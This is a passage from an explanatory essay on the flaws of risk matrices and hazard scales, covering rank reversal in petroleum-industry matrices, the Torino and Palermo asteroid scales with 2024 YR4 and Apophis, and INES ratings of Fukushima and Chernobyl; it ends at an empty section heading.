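The most detailed check of published matrices comes from petroleum engineering. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched an industry database and found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices. They kept the 30 that dated from 2000 or later, both recommended and demonstrated a matrix, and didn't repeat an example. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight, a hazard in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than hazards in red cells. Because the review selected papers that recommended matrices, it shows what engineers were teaching one another, but not how often companies made worse decisions as a result.

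The main example in the paper by Thomas and colleagues is a well that loses fluid during drilling. The team has to decide which of three possible consequences to address first. Thomas and colleagues chose the loss values below to represent each band.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid loss | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 | $1.2 million |
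| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 | $2.5 million |

With the usual numbering, in which the highest score ranks first, the matrix puts the three outcomes in the reverse order of their expected losses. Five of the 30 papers numbered their bands the other way, so that the lowest score ranks first, and this moves the blowout from last place to first. Small changes to the band limits could also reorder the outcomes. The top loss band has no upper limit, so a loss of $20 million gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

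The meanings of words also differed between the papers. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one and more than once in ten years in another.

The review's evidence that assessors avoid the ends of a scale is weaker. In the six papers with enough data, 83 per cent of likelihood ratings but only 52 per cent of severity ratings were in the middle of the scale. Random ratings on a five-step scale would fall on the middle three steps 60 per cent of the time. *Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023), a risk consultant's defence of these tables, gives another possible reason for middle ratings: organisations have usually dealt with hazards that are both likely and ruinous, and don't bother to list those that are neither.

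Krisper collects 24 problems with risk matrices and sorts them by stage: four arise in choosing the factors, eight in rating them, four in combining the ratings, six in ranking the results and two in making the decision. Some of these problems also affect other methods. As Krisper acknowledges, a team that replaces its matrix with calculations can still overlook an important factor, and may still wait years to learn whether its estimates were any good. Range compression, arbitrary cut-offs and rank reversal are more specific to matrices.

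To illustrate rank reversal, Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with an aeroplane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the aeroplane 4 × 1 = 4. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, but 52 half-litres come to 26. The aeroplane leaks 200 litres a year, nearly eight times as much as the car despite its lower score, so the reversal is worse than Krisper suggests. If the ratings were added instead of multiplied, both would score 5.

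### What tenfold steps guarantee

Addition works better here because each leak-size band is ten times the one below it. If every step on both axes is tenfold, adding the band numbers strictly limits ranking errors.

Write a likelihood in band x as p = a × 10ˣ⁺ᵘ, where u is its position within the band, from 0 up to but not including 1. Write a loss in band z as L = b × 10ᶻ⁺ᵛ, with v defined in the same way. The constants a and b fix where the bands start. The expected loss is then

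pL = ab × 10ˢ⁺ʷ,

where s = x + z is the score and w = u + v is at least 0 and less than 2. The difference in w between two hazards must therefore be greater than −2 and less than 2. Three results follow:

- If the scores are equal, the expected losses differ by a factor of less than 10² = 100.
- If one hazard leads by one step, its expected loss is more than 10¹⁻² = 1/10 of the other's. The order may be wrong, but by a factor of less than 10.
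- If one hazard leads by two steps, its expected loss is more than 10²⁻² = 1 times the other's, so the order is always right.

For example, suppose likelihood bands 1 to 3 are 0.1–1 per cent, 1–10 per cent and 10–100 per cent, and the loss bands are $1,000–$10,000, $10,000–$100,000 and $100,000–$1 million. A value on a border belongs to the higher band.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
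|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1% | $10,000 | 2 + 2 = 4 | $100 |
| D | 9.9% | $99,000 | 2 + 2 = 4 | $9,801 |
| E | 10% | $10,000 | 3 + 2 = 5 | $1,000 |
| F | 10% | $100,000 | 3 + 3 = 6 | $10,000 |

C and D tie, although D's expected loss is 98 times C's. E ranks above D, although D's expected loss is nearly ten times E's. F correctly ranks above D, and no hazard that scores 4 can reach F's expected loss.

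If each step is a factor of k instead of ten, the limits are k² for a tie and k for a one-step lead, and a two-step lead still guarantees the right order. Steps of about 3.2 would reduce the limits to 10 and 3.2 but require twice as many bands, because two such steps make a factor of ten. Adding a third rating weakens the guarantee. According to Krisper, the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 adds together logarithmic ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. If its steps were exactly tenfold, two risks with equal totals could differ by a factor of almost 1,000, and only a lead of at least three steps would guarantee the right order.

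The proof requires every band to have a lower and an upper limit. A bottom band of "less than 0.1 per cent" also includes one chance in a billion, so a hazard in that band could be a smaller risk than one in a closed band, however far ahead its score is. The steps on both axes must also be the same size. In the drilling matrix, likelihood mostly doubles from band to band, while the loss mostly rises four or five times. Adding its band numbers would still put the severe fluid loss (9) above the blowout (8).

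The ratings must be right as well. If an assessor puts one hazard one band too high, a two-step lead may be only a one-step lead. Such mistakes are easy to make when the outcome is uncertain, as Cox also points out. Suppose a kitchen has a 10 per cent chance of a fire each year. Ninety-five per cent of fires cost $2,000, and the rest cost $300,000. An assessor who rates the usual fire scores the hazard 3 for likelihood and 1 for severity, a total of 4. One who rates the worst fire, which has a 0.5 per cent chance, scores it 1 + 3 = 4. One who uses the average cost of a fire, $16,900, scores it 3 + 2 = 5. The team should choose one of these conventions before rating anything.

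A company should also decide how finely to divide its hazards. The same pipeline may get 20 green ratings if the company lists it as 20 sections, but a single red rating if the company lists it as a whole. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that a matrix can't show how many low risks equal a medium one.

### Whether matrices improve decisions

Cox did not call for the abolition of matrices. He concluded that people should use them "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Talbot builds his defence on that sentence. He argues that critics often test badly designed tables, and treat the matrix as the whole assessment when a competent team would also use threat studies, historical data and a separate review of what to do about each risk. In his view, matrices help people start a discussion and are good enough for simple hazards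 such as lifting heavy boxes. He agrees that multiplying the two ratings sets a matrix up to fail. His observation that many successful organisations use matrices is weaker evidence, since unsuccessful ones may use them just as often. (His article also promotes software for building them.)

*What Is Missing in Offshore Explosive Ordnance Disposal Risk Assessment?* reviews methods for assessing unexploded munitions at sea. It likewise describes multiplied scores as error-prone but says a matrix is useful for a rough overview.

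A matrix is best used for screening, provided the team has built it for that purpose. If every band has upper and lower limits a factor of ten apart, and the likelihood and severity ratings are added, the team can trust the ranking of any two hazards whose totals differ by two or more. It can then make proper estimates for hazards with closer totals. A matrix with equal steps starting at zero could lead the team to screen out a hazard that matters more than the ones it keeps.

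Cox also points out that the categories can't be the basis for allocating resources efficiently. As with the house owner's pump, the best purchase depends on what a measure costs and how much loss it prevents, and a matrix shows neither.

Thomas and colleagues would rather abandon matrices. They compare matrices to bloodletting, which doctors could have rejected before they had a better treatment. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when oil engineers at a 2013 conference answered that matrices were still good for communication, Bratvold, one of Thomas's co-authors, replied that "using risk matrices mean we are having the wrong conversation". But Thomas and colleagues concede in a footnote that a matrix may be better than nothing, because any method that gets people discussing risks helps.

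They knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and research since 2024 has not settled whether they do. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, asked healthcare professionals to assess the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a graphical method that let them mark a range on each axis. They describe their study as the first empirical comparison of the two methods. The answers differed systematically, especially for likelihood, but this doesn't show which method was more accurate or would have led to better decisions.

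*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives weather services a way to score matrix-based forecasts against what happened. The method scores each severity column separately, except the mildest, then adds up the scores. The paper rules out using the product of certainty and severity because it is inconsistent with the rule for choosing which warning to issue. A service could use these scores to find out whether its forecasters are improving, but the method assumes that the matrix itself is an adequate model of the risk.

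The alternatives to likelihood-by-severity tables also lack good evidence. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* notes that researchers have not evaluated many of them in detail, or have tried them only in case studies. A more useful trial would give similar teams the same hazards and budget, have some use a table and others use rough numerical estimates, and compare how much loss their choices prevented.

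## Rating a hazard whose probability keeps changing: asteroid impact scales

Astronomers may revise a new asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth every day for weeks, whereas most teams fill in a risk matrix once and review it occasionally. The public can watch the asteroid's level change on the Torino scale, which is in effect a likelihood-by-severity table with some slanted borders, so the same tests for ranking errors apply to it. Its users also have to decide how to interpret a level that will very probably return to zero within months.

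### Two inputs and eleven levels

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, presented an early version of the Torino scale at a United Nations conference in 1995. Astronomers adopted a revised version at a workshop in Turin (Torino in Italian) in June 1999, and MIT News reported in July that the International Astronomical Union had endorsed it.

The level depends on p, the probability that the object will hit the Earth on a given date within the next century, and E, the energy it would release, in megatons of TNT. The energy depends on the object's speed, which astronomers know precisely, and its mass, which they usually have to infer from its brightness. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, put the usual error in the mass at a factor of about two.

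Some borders between levels are simple cut-offs. The slanted ones use the formula

B(c) = (log₁₀E − c)/3 + (log₁₀p + 2)/2,

where c is −1, 2 or 5, depending on the border.

| Level | Colour | Conditions | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | E below 1, or B(−1) < 0 | No hazard |
| 1 | Green | E at least 1, p below 1%, B(−1) ≥ 0, B(2) < 0 | Routine discovery |
| 2 | Yellow | p below 1%, B(2) ≥ 0, B(5) < 0 | Somewhat close pass |
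| 3 | Yellow | p from 1% to 99%, E from 1 to 100 | Possible local destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | p from 1% to 99%, E at least 100, B(5) < 0 | Possible regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange | p below 99%, E below 100,000, B(5) ≥ 0 | Serious threat of regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | p below 1%, B(5) ≥ 0 | Serious threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | p from 1% to 99%, E at least 100,000 | Unprecedented threat of global catastrophe |
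| 8 | Red | p at least 99%, E from 1 to 100 | Certain local destruction |
| 9 | Red | p at least 99%, E from 100 to 100,000 | Certain regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | p at least 99%, E at least 100,000 | Certain global catastrophe |

A thousandfold increase in energy offsets a hundredfold fall in probability along a slanted border. Binzel's paper, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), explains that level 1 corresponds roughly to the annual chance of an impact of that size. Big impacts are rarer, so big objects reach level 1 at lower probabilities. An 8-megaton asteroid needs a chance of about 1 in 1,900. *2024 YR4* (2026), a study of archived telescope images, reports that the asteroid 2025 FA22, which is on the order of a hundred metres across, reached level 1 at 1 in 8,300. The study calls the scale "semi-arbitrary".

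Levels that share a border don't always have consecutive numbers. Objects below 100 megatons are never rated level 2, so a small asteroid whose impact probability passes 1 per cent goes straight from level 1 to level 3.

### New words for the same numbers

In the first version, level 1 meant "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers understood this as a reminder to keep tracking the object, but Binzel told Rayl (2005, *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*) that the public heard "uh-oh, astronomers are worried". Critics complained that the scale was frightening people, the opposite of its purpose.

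Binzel and other astronomers published new wording in late 2004 and publicised it the following April. They relabelled level 1 "normal" and changed the label for levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". According to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, the calculations stayed the same.

Binzel had also followed the criticism of the American terror-alert colours, especially the complaint that they didn't tell the public when to be concerned or what to do, and he tried to address it in his own scale. The current text, published by NASA's centre for near-Earth object studies (CNEOS), therefore states whose attention an object deserves and when governments might start planning. At levels 1 to 4, it adds that new observations will probably return the object to level 0. Readers still have to look up what a level means, and Binzel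 compares the scale to a decoder ring.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. Three monitoring systems, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian group, soon estimated a chance of about 0.05 per cent that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Their estimates differed by less than 20 per cent. But the border between levels 0 and 1 for an asteroid of this size is also about 0.05 per cent, so the two European systems rated it level 1 and NASA's rated it level 0 (Borzych, 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*). NASA's system raised it to level 1 within three days.

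| Date | Probability of Earth impact | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | 0 or 1 |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.4% (ESA) | 3 |
| 21 February | 0.16% (ESA) | 1, by the formula |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

The January figure comes from *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the first official impact warning from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN). The last figure comes from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

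The asteroid was fading as it moved away. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full moon then prevented any observations from 9 to 15 February. The asteroid stayed at level 3 that week because astronomers had no new data. When the sky darkened again, only large telescopes could see it. On 19 February, the day after the impact probability peaked, new data from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

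### Why the probability rises before it falls

Astronomers can usually work out the path of a new asteroid better than its timing. The places where it might be on the day of the encounter therefore form a long, thin line, and the Earth covers a small part of that line. Each new observation shortens the line. While the Earth is still on the line, it covers a growing share of it, so the probability of impact rises. Once the line no longer reaches the Earth, the probability drops to almost zero. If the asteroid is going to hit, the line shrinks onto the Earth and the probability climbs to 100 per cent.

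The same thing happened again with the Moon, and this time the published figures are detailed enough to check the arithmetic. When astronomers ruled out an Earth impact in February 2025, the Moon was still on the line, and NASA gave a 1.7 per cent chance of a lunar impact. By that summer it was about 4 per cent. According to de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, the best estimate of the asteroid's position then had a standard deviation of σ = 23,000 km along the line. It lay about d = 9,800 km from the middle of the stretch that would mean a collision, and that stretch was w = 2,630 km long. For a bell-shaped uncertainty much wider than the target,

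p ≈ w/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−d²/2σ²) = 0.0456 × 0.913 = 4.2%.

The next table keeps the best estimate in the same place and changes only the uncertainty.

| Standard deviation | Probability of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 46,000 km | 2.2% |
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 9,800 km | 6.5% |
| 2,500 km | 0.03% |

The probability rises until the uncertainty is about equal to the predicted miss distance, then falls sharply. In practice the rise is less smooth, because the best estimate also moves with each observation. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again, which reduced the standard deviation to 720 km. The new orbit passes 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. De Wit and colleagues could therefore rule out a lunar impact, along with any impact on the Earth in the next 100 years.

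A sound probability already reflects what the next observations might show. If astronomers expected their estimate to go up on average, they should raise it now. The rise so far is therefore no reason to expect a further one, although one reader who commented on the updates that ESA (2025) posted online calculated that, if the growth continued, the chance of an impact would pass 50 per cent by 2032. Most estimates that reach 3 per cent later fall to zero, and a few rise to 100 per cent. For the same reason, an asteroid with a 1 per cent chance of impact has at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 3 per cent.

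A rise to level 3 followed by a fall to 0 therefore does not mean that anyone made a mistake, although Binzel complained to Rayl that reporters often describe it that way. He compared the change to that in a hurricane forecast, which meteorologists revise as they track the storm.

### Apophis at level 4

The only asteroid to reach a higher level was Apophis, in December 2004. Its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7 per cent, slightly less than 2024 YR4's peak. But Apophis is about 335 metres across and 2024 YR4 only about 60, so an Apophis impact would have released well over the 100-megaton border, and it reached level 4. *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, a 2005 report on Space.com, suggested that far fewer people had heard about it because it happened over Christmas.

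The Apophis alert lasted only a few days because astronomers found the asteroid in images that another survey had taken three months before its discovery. 2024 YR4 spent more than three weeks at level 3. Micheli and colleagues searched the archives for earlier images of it but found none. The most promising images, from September 2016, covered the spot where the asteroid would have been if it were on course to hit the Earth, but it would have been barely bright enough to see, so its absence did not rule out an impact. The length of an alert therefore depends partly on whether older images happen to show the asteroid.

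Under the present wording, levels 3 and 4 merit attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away. When Apophis was rated level 4, its encounter was more than 24 years away. When 2024 YR4 was rated level 3, its encounter was less than eight years away, so it merited public attention and Apophis did not, despite its lower level. Binzel's 2000 paper recommends reporting the level "inseparably with the date of close encounter". Without the date, level 4 fails the same-response test because readers can't tell whether it calls for public attention.

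### Rank reversals on the Torino scale

Suppose an asteroid 2 km across has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the Earth. If it hit at 20 km a second, it would release roughly 500,000 megatons. With these values, the formula gives B(2) = 1.23 − 0.5 = 0.73 and B(5) = 0.23 − 0.5 = −0.27, so the asteroid is at level 2.

For 2024 YR4, 8 megatons is a reasonable round figure for the energy of an Earth impact. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimates 6.5 megatons for a strike on the Moon, and the Earth's stronger gravity would have made the asteroid hit harder. Multiplying probability by energy gives the expected energy, which Chesley and colleagues use as a measure of the hazard itself.

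| Object | Probability | Energy (megatons) | Expected energy (megatons) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km asteroid | 0.1% | 500,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 2024 YR4 at its peak | 3.1% | 8 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Invented large asteroid | 98% | 100,000 | 98,000 | 7 |
| Invented small asteroid | 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 8 |

The first two rows show a rank reversal by a factor of about 2,000. Energy is only a rough guide to harm, since the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, roughly with the two-thirds power. Judged by area destroyed, the 2 km asteroid would still be about 50 times the greater hazard, before counting any effect on the global climate.

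Chesley and colleagues trace the problem to the slanted borders. One asteroid on the border between levels 1 and 2 might have a 1 per cent chance of releasing 100 megatons, while another might have a 0.01 per cent chance of releasing 100,000 megatons. The second has ten times the expected energy. They conclude that the scale understates the danger of very large impacts and overstates the danger of small ones.

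Binzel's paper gives the level's purpose as showing how much public concern an encounter warrants, and CNEOS describes higher levels as more extraordinary events. The designers did not intend the level to measure expected loss. This is a fair defence of how the scale compares the 2 km asteroid with 2024 YR4. Officials can act on a 3 per cent chance of losing a city within eight years, such as by notifying other governments and checking whether a deflection mission is feasible. A 1 in 1,000 chance mostly creates work for astronomers, who will track a 2 km asteroid whatever its level.

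Even on these terms, it is hard to accept the level 2 text's claim that there is "no cause for public attention or public concern". Chesley and colleagues put the energy needed for a global catastrophe below that of a 2 km asteroid, and many people would want to hear about a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a catastrophe. The next step up is also abrupt, since a rise in probability from 1 in 300 to 1 in 290 would move the asteroid from level 2 to level 6, where government planning may be warranted if the possible impact is within three decades.

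The last two rows of the table are even harder to defend. They rank a certain 1-megaton explosion above a 98 per cent chance of a global catastrophe, though nobody would pay more attention to the explosion. In practice this ranking might not last long, since more observations would probably soon move the large asteroid to level 10 or level 0. No asteroid has ever been rated above level 4, so the upper half of the scale is untested.

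Sympathetic accounts of the scale also mix up the two purposes. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* calls it a guide to how people should respond, but also compares it to hurricane categories and presents it as a measure of the severity of an approaching danger.

### The Palermo scale

Chesley and colleagues proposed a second scale for specialists, who have to decide which of many unlikely impacts deserve telescope time. The Palermo scale compares an asteroid with the background risk, meaning the chance that some other object of at least the same energy will hit the Earth first:

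P = log₁₀[p/(f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8).

Here T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the average number of impacts a year with at least that energy. A value of 0 means the asteroid is exactly as threatening as the background, +1 means ten times as threatening, and −2 means a hundredth as threatening.

For 2024 YR4 on 18 February 2025, E was about 8 and T was 7.84 years.

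1. The background frequency is f = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) = 0.0057 a year, or one impact in about 176 years.
2. Over 7.84 years this gives a background risk of 0.0057 × 7.84 = 0.045.
3. The ratio is 0.031/0.045 = 0.70, and its logarithm is −0.16.

Even at its peak, 2024 YR4 was slightly less likely to hit the Earth by the end of 2032 than some other object with at least as much energy, according to the 2002 estimate of how often impacts happen. Apophis had reached 1.10 on the Palermo scale, according to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*, which is nearly 13 times the background risk. The imaginary 2 km asteroid would score 2.2 if it had the same impact date as 2024 YR4, so the scale correctly ranks it above 2024 YR4.

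The Palermo scale depends on the date of a possible impact as well as its expected energy, so a higher expected energy doesn't always mean a higher rating. In early data, 2001 WN5 had an expected energy of 0.89 megatons for a possible impact in 2070, and 2001 VK5 had 0.59 megatons for one in 2011. The second asteroid still rated higher, at −0.62 against −1.19, because its date was nearer. As an extreme case, Chesley and colleagues also rated Eros, a large asteroid with roughly a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth around a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, but its Palermo value is only −3.9, and they judged it a matter for future generations.

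A continuous scale avoids the jumps between Torino levels, but its decimals can suggest more precision than the data support. In February 2025, ESA could say only that 2024 YR4 was between 40 and 90 metres across. If 60 metres corresponds to 8 megatons, the impact energy would be between about 2.4 and 27 megatons, giving Palermo values from −0.6 to +0.3, on both sides of the background risk. The Torino level would be 3 for any size in that range. Binzel objects that the public would need a scientist to explain a Palermo value.

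### What neither number includes

The Torino formula leaves out the time remaining before impact, which appears only in the advice attached to some levels. The Palermo formula includes it, but only as the period over which to count background impacts. If 2024 YR4 had still had a 3.1 per cent chance of impact one year before the possible impact date, its Palermo value would have been about 0.74 instead of −0.16. The higher value would not have shown whether there was still time to build and launch a spacecraft.

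Neither scale accounts for where the asteroid might hit. The IAWN warning described a corridor of possible impact sites that included northern South America and parts of Africa, so governments there had much more reason to follow the news than Canada's did.

For decisions in early 2025, the most important thing the scales left out was the chance that new observations would soon show whether an impact would happen. Suppose two asteroids each have a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in eight years with the same energy. Telescopes can follow the first for another two months, while the second is about to disappear from view until a year before impact. Both have the same Torino level and Palermo value. It makes sense to observe the first for two more months before spending money on a deflection mission, but waiting for new observations of the second could use up nearly all the time available.

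2024 YR4 was somewhere in between. It would soon be too faint for ground-based telescopes to see again until 2028. Davide Farnocchia, who calculates asteroid orbits for NASA, told Billings of Scientific American that talk of deflecting it was premature because further observations would probably rule out an impact. On 3 February, the international group that plans space missions against asteroids decided to keep monitoring it and to meet again in late April or May, as it faded from view, or sooner if the risk rose sharply.

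According to ESA, that group coordinates a response when an object is larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1 per cent chance of impact within 50 years, rather than at a set Torino level. IAWN coordinates observations when an object is larger than 10 metres and has more than a 1 per cent chance of impact. Both rules keep size and probability separate, so officials can see which one has changed. A public notice could also give the probability separately, beside the Torino level, with the possible impact date and the date of the next observations likely to settle whether the object will hit.

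Such notices will probably become more common. Asteroids now reach level 1 two or three times a year, and Borzych expects two new observatories alone to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can find today. De Wit and colleagues warn that many of the small ones will fade before anyone can determine their orbits precisely, in which case some could keep a raised level for years.

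## Setting the top of the scale: Fukushima and Chernobyl at level 7

No asteroid has come near the top of the Torino scale, but regulators have rated two accidents at level 7, the top of the nuclear event scale. These were the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan. They share a rating although Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much radioactive material.

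The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed it to tell the public how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Each country rates its own events, including radioactive sources lost from hospitals and transport accidents as well as reactor failures.

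### Three ratings and one level

Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), a country rates an event in three areas, and the highest rating becomes the level.

| Area | What assessors look at | Highest possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Radioactive material released, or doses to people | 7 for a release, 6 for doses |
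| Barriers and controls on site | Melted fuel, spills and radiation inside the plant | 5 |
| Defence in depth | Safety measures that failed, even if nobody came to harm | 3 |

Defence in depth is the set of safety layers between a fault and an accident. If some layers fail and the rest hold, nobody is hurt, but an accident has become more likely. Without defence in depth as its third area, INES would rate every such near miss at level 0, and most reported events are near misses. INES therefore mainly measures likelihood at the bottom of the scale and severity at the top.

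Because only the highest rating counts, events at the same level can have little in common. In 1979 more than a tenth of the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The containment held, and nobody off the site could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts, about what people get from natural sources in a few months. The damage to the core alone puts the accident at level 5. The manual includes a worked example closely modelled on a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in which people broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source and four died. The example is also rated level 5, because one radiation death is enough for level 4 and more than three raise the rating by one level.

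### Converting a release to iodine-131

Only a release of radioactive material can take an event to level 7. Some isotopes are far more harmful than others, so assessors convert each one released to the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. They multiply the quantity of caesium-137 by 40, strontium-90 by 20 and plutonium-239 by 10,000, count noble gases as zero, and add up the results. The unit is the terabecquerel (TBq), a trillion radioactive decays a second. The manual suggests borders of 500 TBq between levels 4 and 5, 5,000 between levels 5 and 6, and 50,000 between levels 6 and 7.

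| Release | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 × 40 | Strontium-90 × 20 | Total (TBq) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fire | 500 to 700 | 20 to 40 × 40 = 800 to 1,600 | – | 1,300 to 2,300 | 5 |
| Waste-tank explosion | – | 13 × 40 = 520 | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | 20,520 | 6 |
| Fukushima, lower estimate | 130,000 | 6,100 × 40 = 244,000 | – | 374,000 | 7 |
| Fukushima, higher estimate | 150,000 | 12,000 × 40 = 480,000 | – | 630,000 | 7 |
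| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 × 40 = 3,400,000 | 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 | 5,400,000 | 7 |

The first two rows are examples from the manual that closely resemble the 1957 accidents at Windscale in England and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The Fukushima figures come from *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a statement by METI, the Japanese ministry then responsible for nuclear safety. Its figure for Chernobyl is 5.2 million TBq because it leaves out strontium. The 14 million TBq that some accounts give for Chernobyl is the unweighted total for all isotopes, so comparing it with 370,000 TBq for Fukushima would make the gap look nearly three times as wide as it was.

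The designers rated large accidents by the release instead of doses because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident is very serious. The level therefore measures what escaped from the plant and is much less informative about what happened to people afterwards.

### From separate level 5s to one level 7

The tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011. *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011) reports that an official Japanese statement on 13 March put reactor 1 at level 4, and that France's nuclear regulator argued for level 5 or 6 the next day. Merrifield was a former US nuclear regulator who by then worked in the industry.

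On 18 March Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), published ratings for each reactor in *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS and Fukushima Dai-ni* (2011).

| Reactor | People and environment | Barriers on site | Defence in depth | Provisional level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | To be determined | 5 | 3 | (5) |
| 4 | To be determined | To be determined | 3 | (3) |

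Nobody yet knew how much radioactive material had escaped, so the first rating could have been anything up to 7. Since the highest of the three ratings sets the level, NISA knew only that reactors 1 to 3 were at level 5 or higher. It put brackets around the levels that still had a rating missing, but the brackets didn't show that these levels could not fall unless the known ratings were wrong. Denis Flory, the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, later said that the Japanese had known they would eventually have to raise the level, depending on the size of the release (Trend's *IAEA* (2011)).

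On 12 April, 32 days after the tsunami, NISA raised the accident to level 7. The agency had estimated a release of 370,000 TBq, and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had separately estimated 630,000 TBq. The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records that NISA now treated reactors 1, 2 and 3 as a single event, while reactor 4 stayed at level 3.

Fukushima would have reached level 7 even if its reactors had been rated separately. If three reactors released 370,000 TBq between them, at least one must have released 123,000 or more, well above the border of 50,000. But rating reactors together could change the level of a smaller accident. Three reactors that each released 30,000 TBq would be at level 6 separately and at level 7 together, just as a pipeline can get a different colour on a risk matrix when a company lists it in sections.

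When the level rose, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan explained in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) that nothing about the accident had changed in recent days and that radiation around the plant was gradually falling. It published the note because it expected many people to misunderstand the news. Merrifield thought the higher rating should have come a week or two earlier, and that the delay made people think the accident was getting worse.

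### What the two accidents had in common

| Quantity | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Release (iodine-131 equivalent) | 5.2 million TBq | 370,000 to 630,000 TBq in the first estimates |
| Early deaths from the accident or radiation | 31 | None from radiation |
| Cancers, as projected in April 2011 | 6,000 extra thyroid cancers | 200 to 1,500 extra cancers of all kinds over 50 years |
| People evacuated | About 116,000 in 1986, and many more later | More than 100,000 |
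| Deaths linked to evacuation | No comparable count | More than 2,000 |

Fukushima released 7 to 12 per cent as much as Chernobyl, according to the April figures. In June 2011 NISA raised its own estimate to 770,000 TBq, about 15 per cent of Chernobyl's release.

The early death counts come from Foreign Policy Blogs' *Fukushima's Level 7 Isn't Like Chernobyl's Level 7*, which also reports that 134 Chernobyl workers were hospitalized with acute radiation sickness. Discover's *Fukushima and Chernobyl* reports the cancer projections, which were made by Robert Gale, a doctor who led a medical team at Chernobyl. The projections are rough, and they aren't directly comparable because the Chernobyl figure covers only one kind of cancer. Even so, the Chernobyl figure is at least four times the Fukushima figure.

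The two accidents were much closer in the number of people who had to leave home. IAEA (2015) noted that many of Fukushima's evacuees still could not return four years later. Japanese authorities have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster, mainly among older people who had to leave their homes, hospitals or care homes. Some had fled the earthquake and tsunami rather than the radiation, and staying might have harmed others, so this figure does not show how many lives a smaller evacuation would have saved. The figure is still far larger than the number of early deaths at Chernobyl.

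None of these deaths could affect the INES level. The manual excludes the emergency response from the rating because countries plan differently and may take precautions that the release doesn't justify. In one of its examples, police evacuate everyone within 2 km of a plant after a release of 42 TBq, and the event is rated level 4 with or without the evacuation. This is sensible if the aim is to grade the accident, since otherwise a government's caution would raise the rating. But a government could also needlessly evacuate a city after a small leak, causing many deaths, without changing the level.

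### How wide level 7 is

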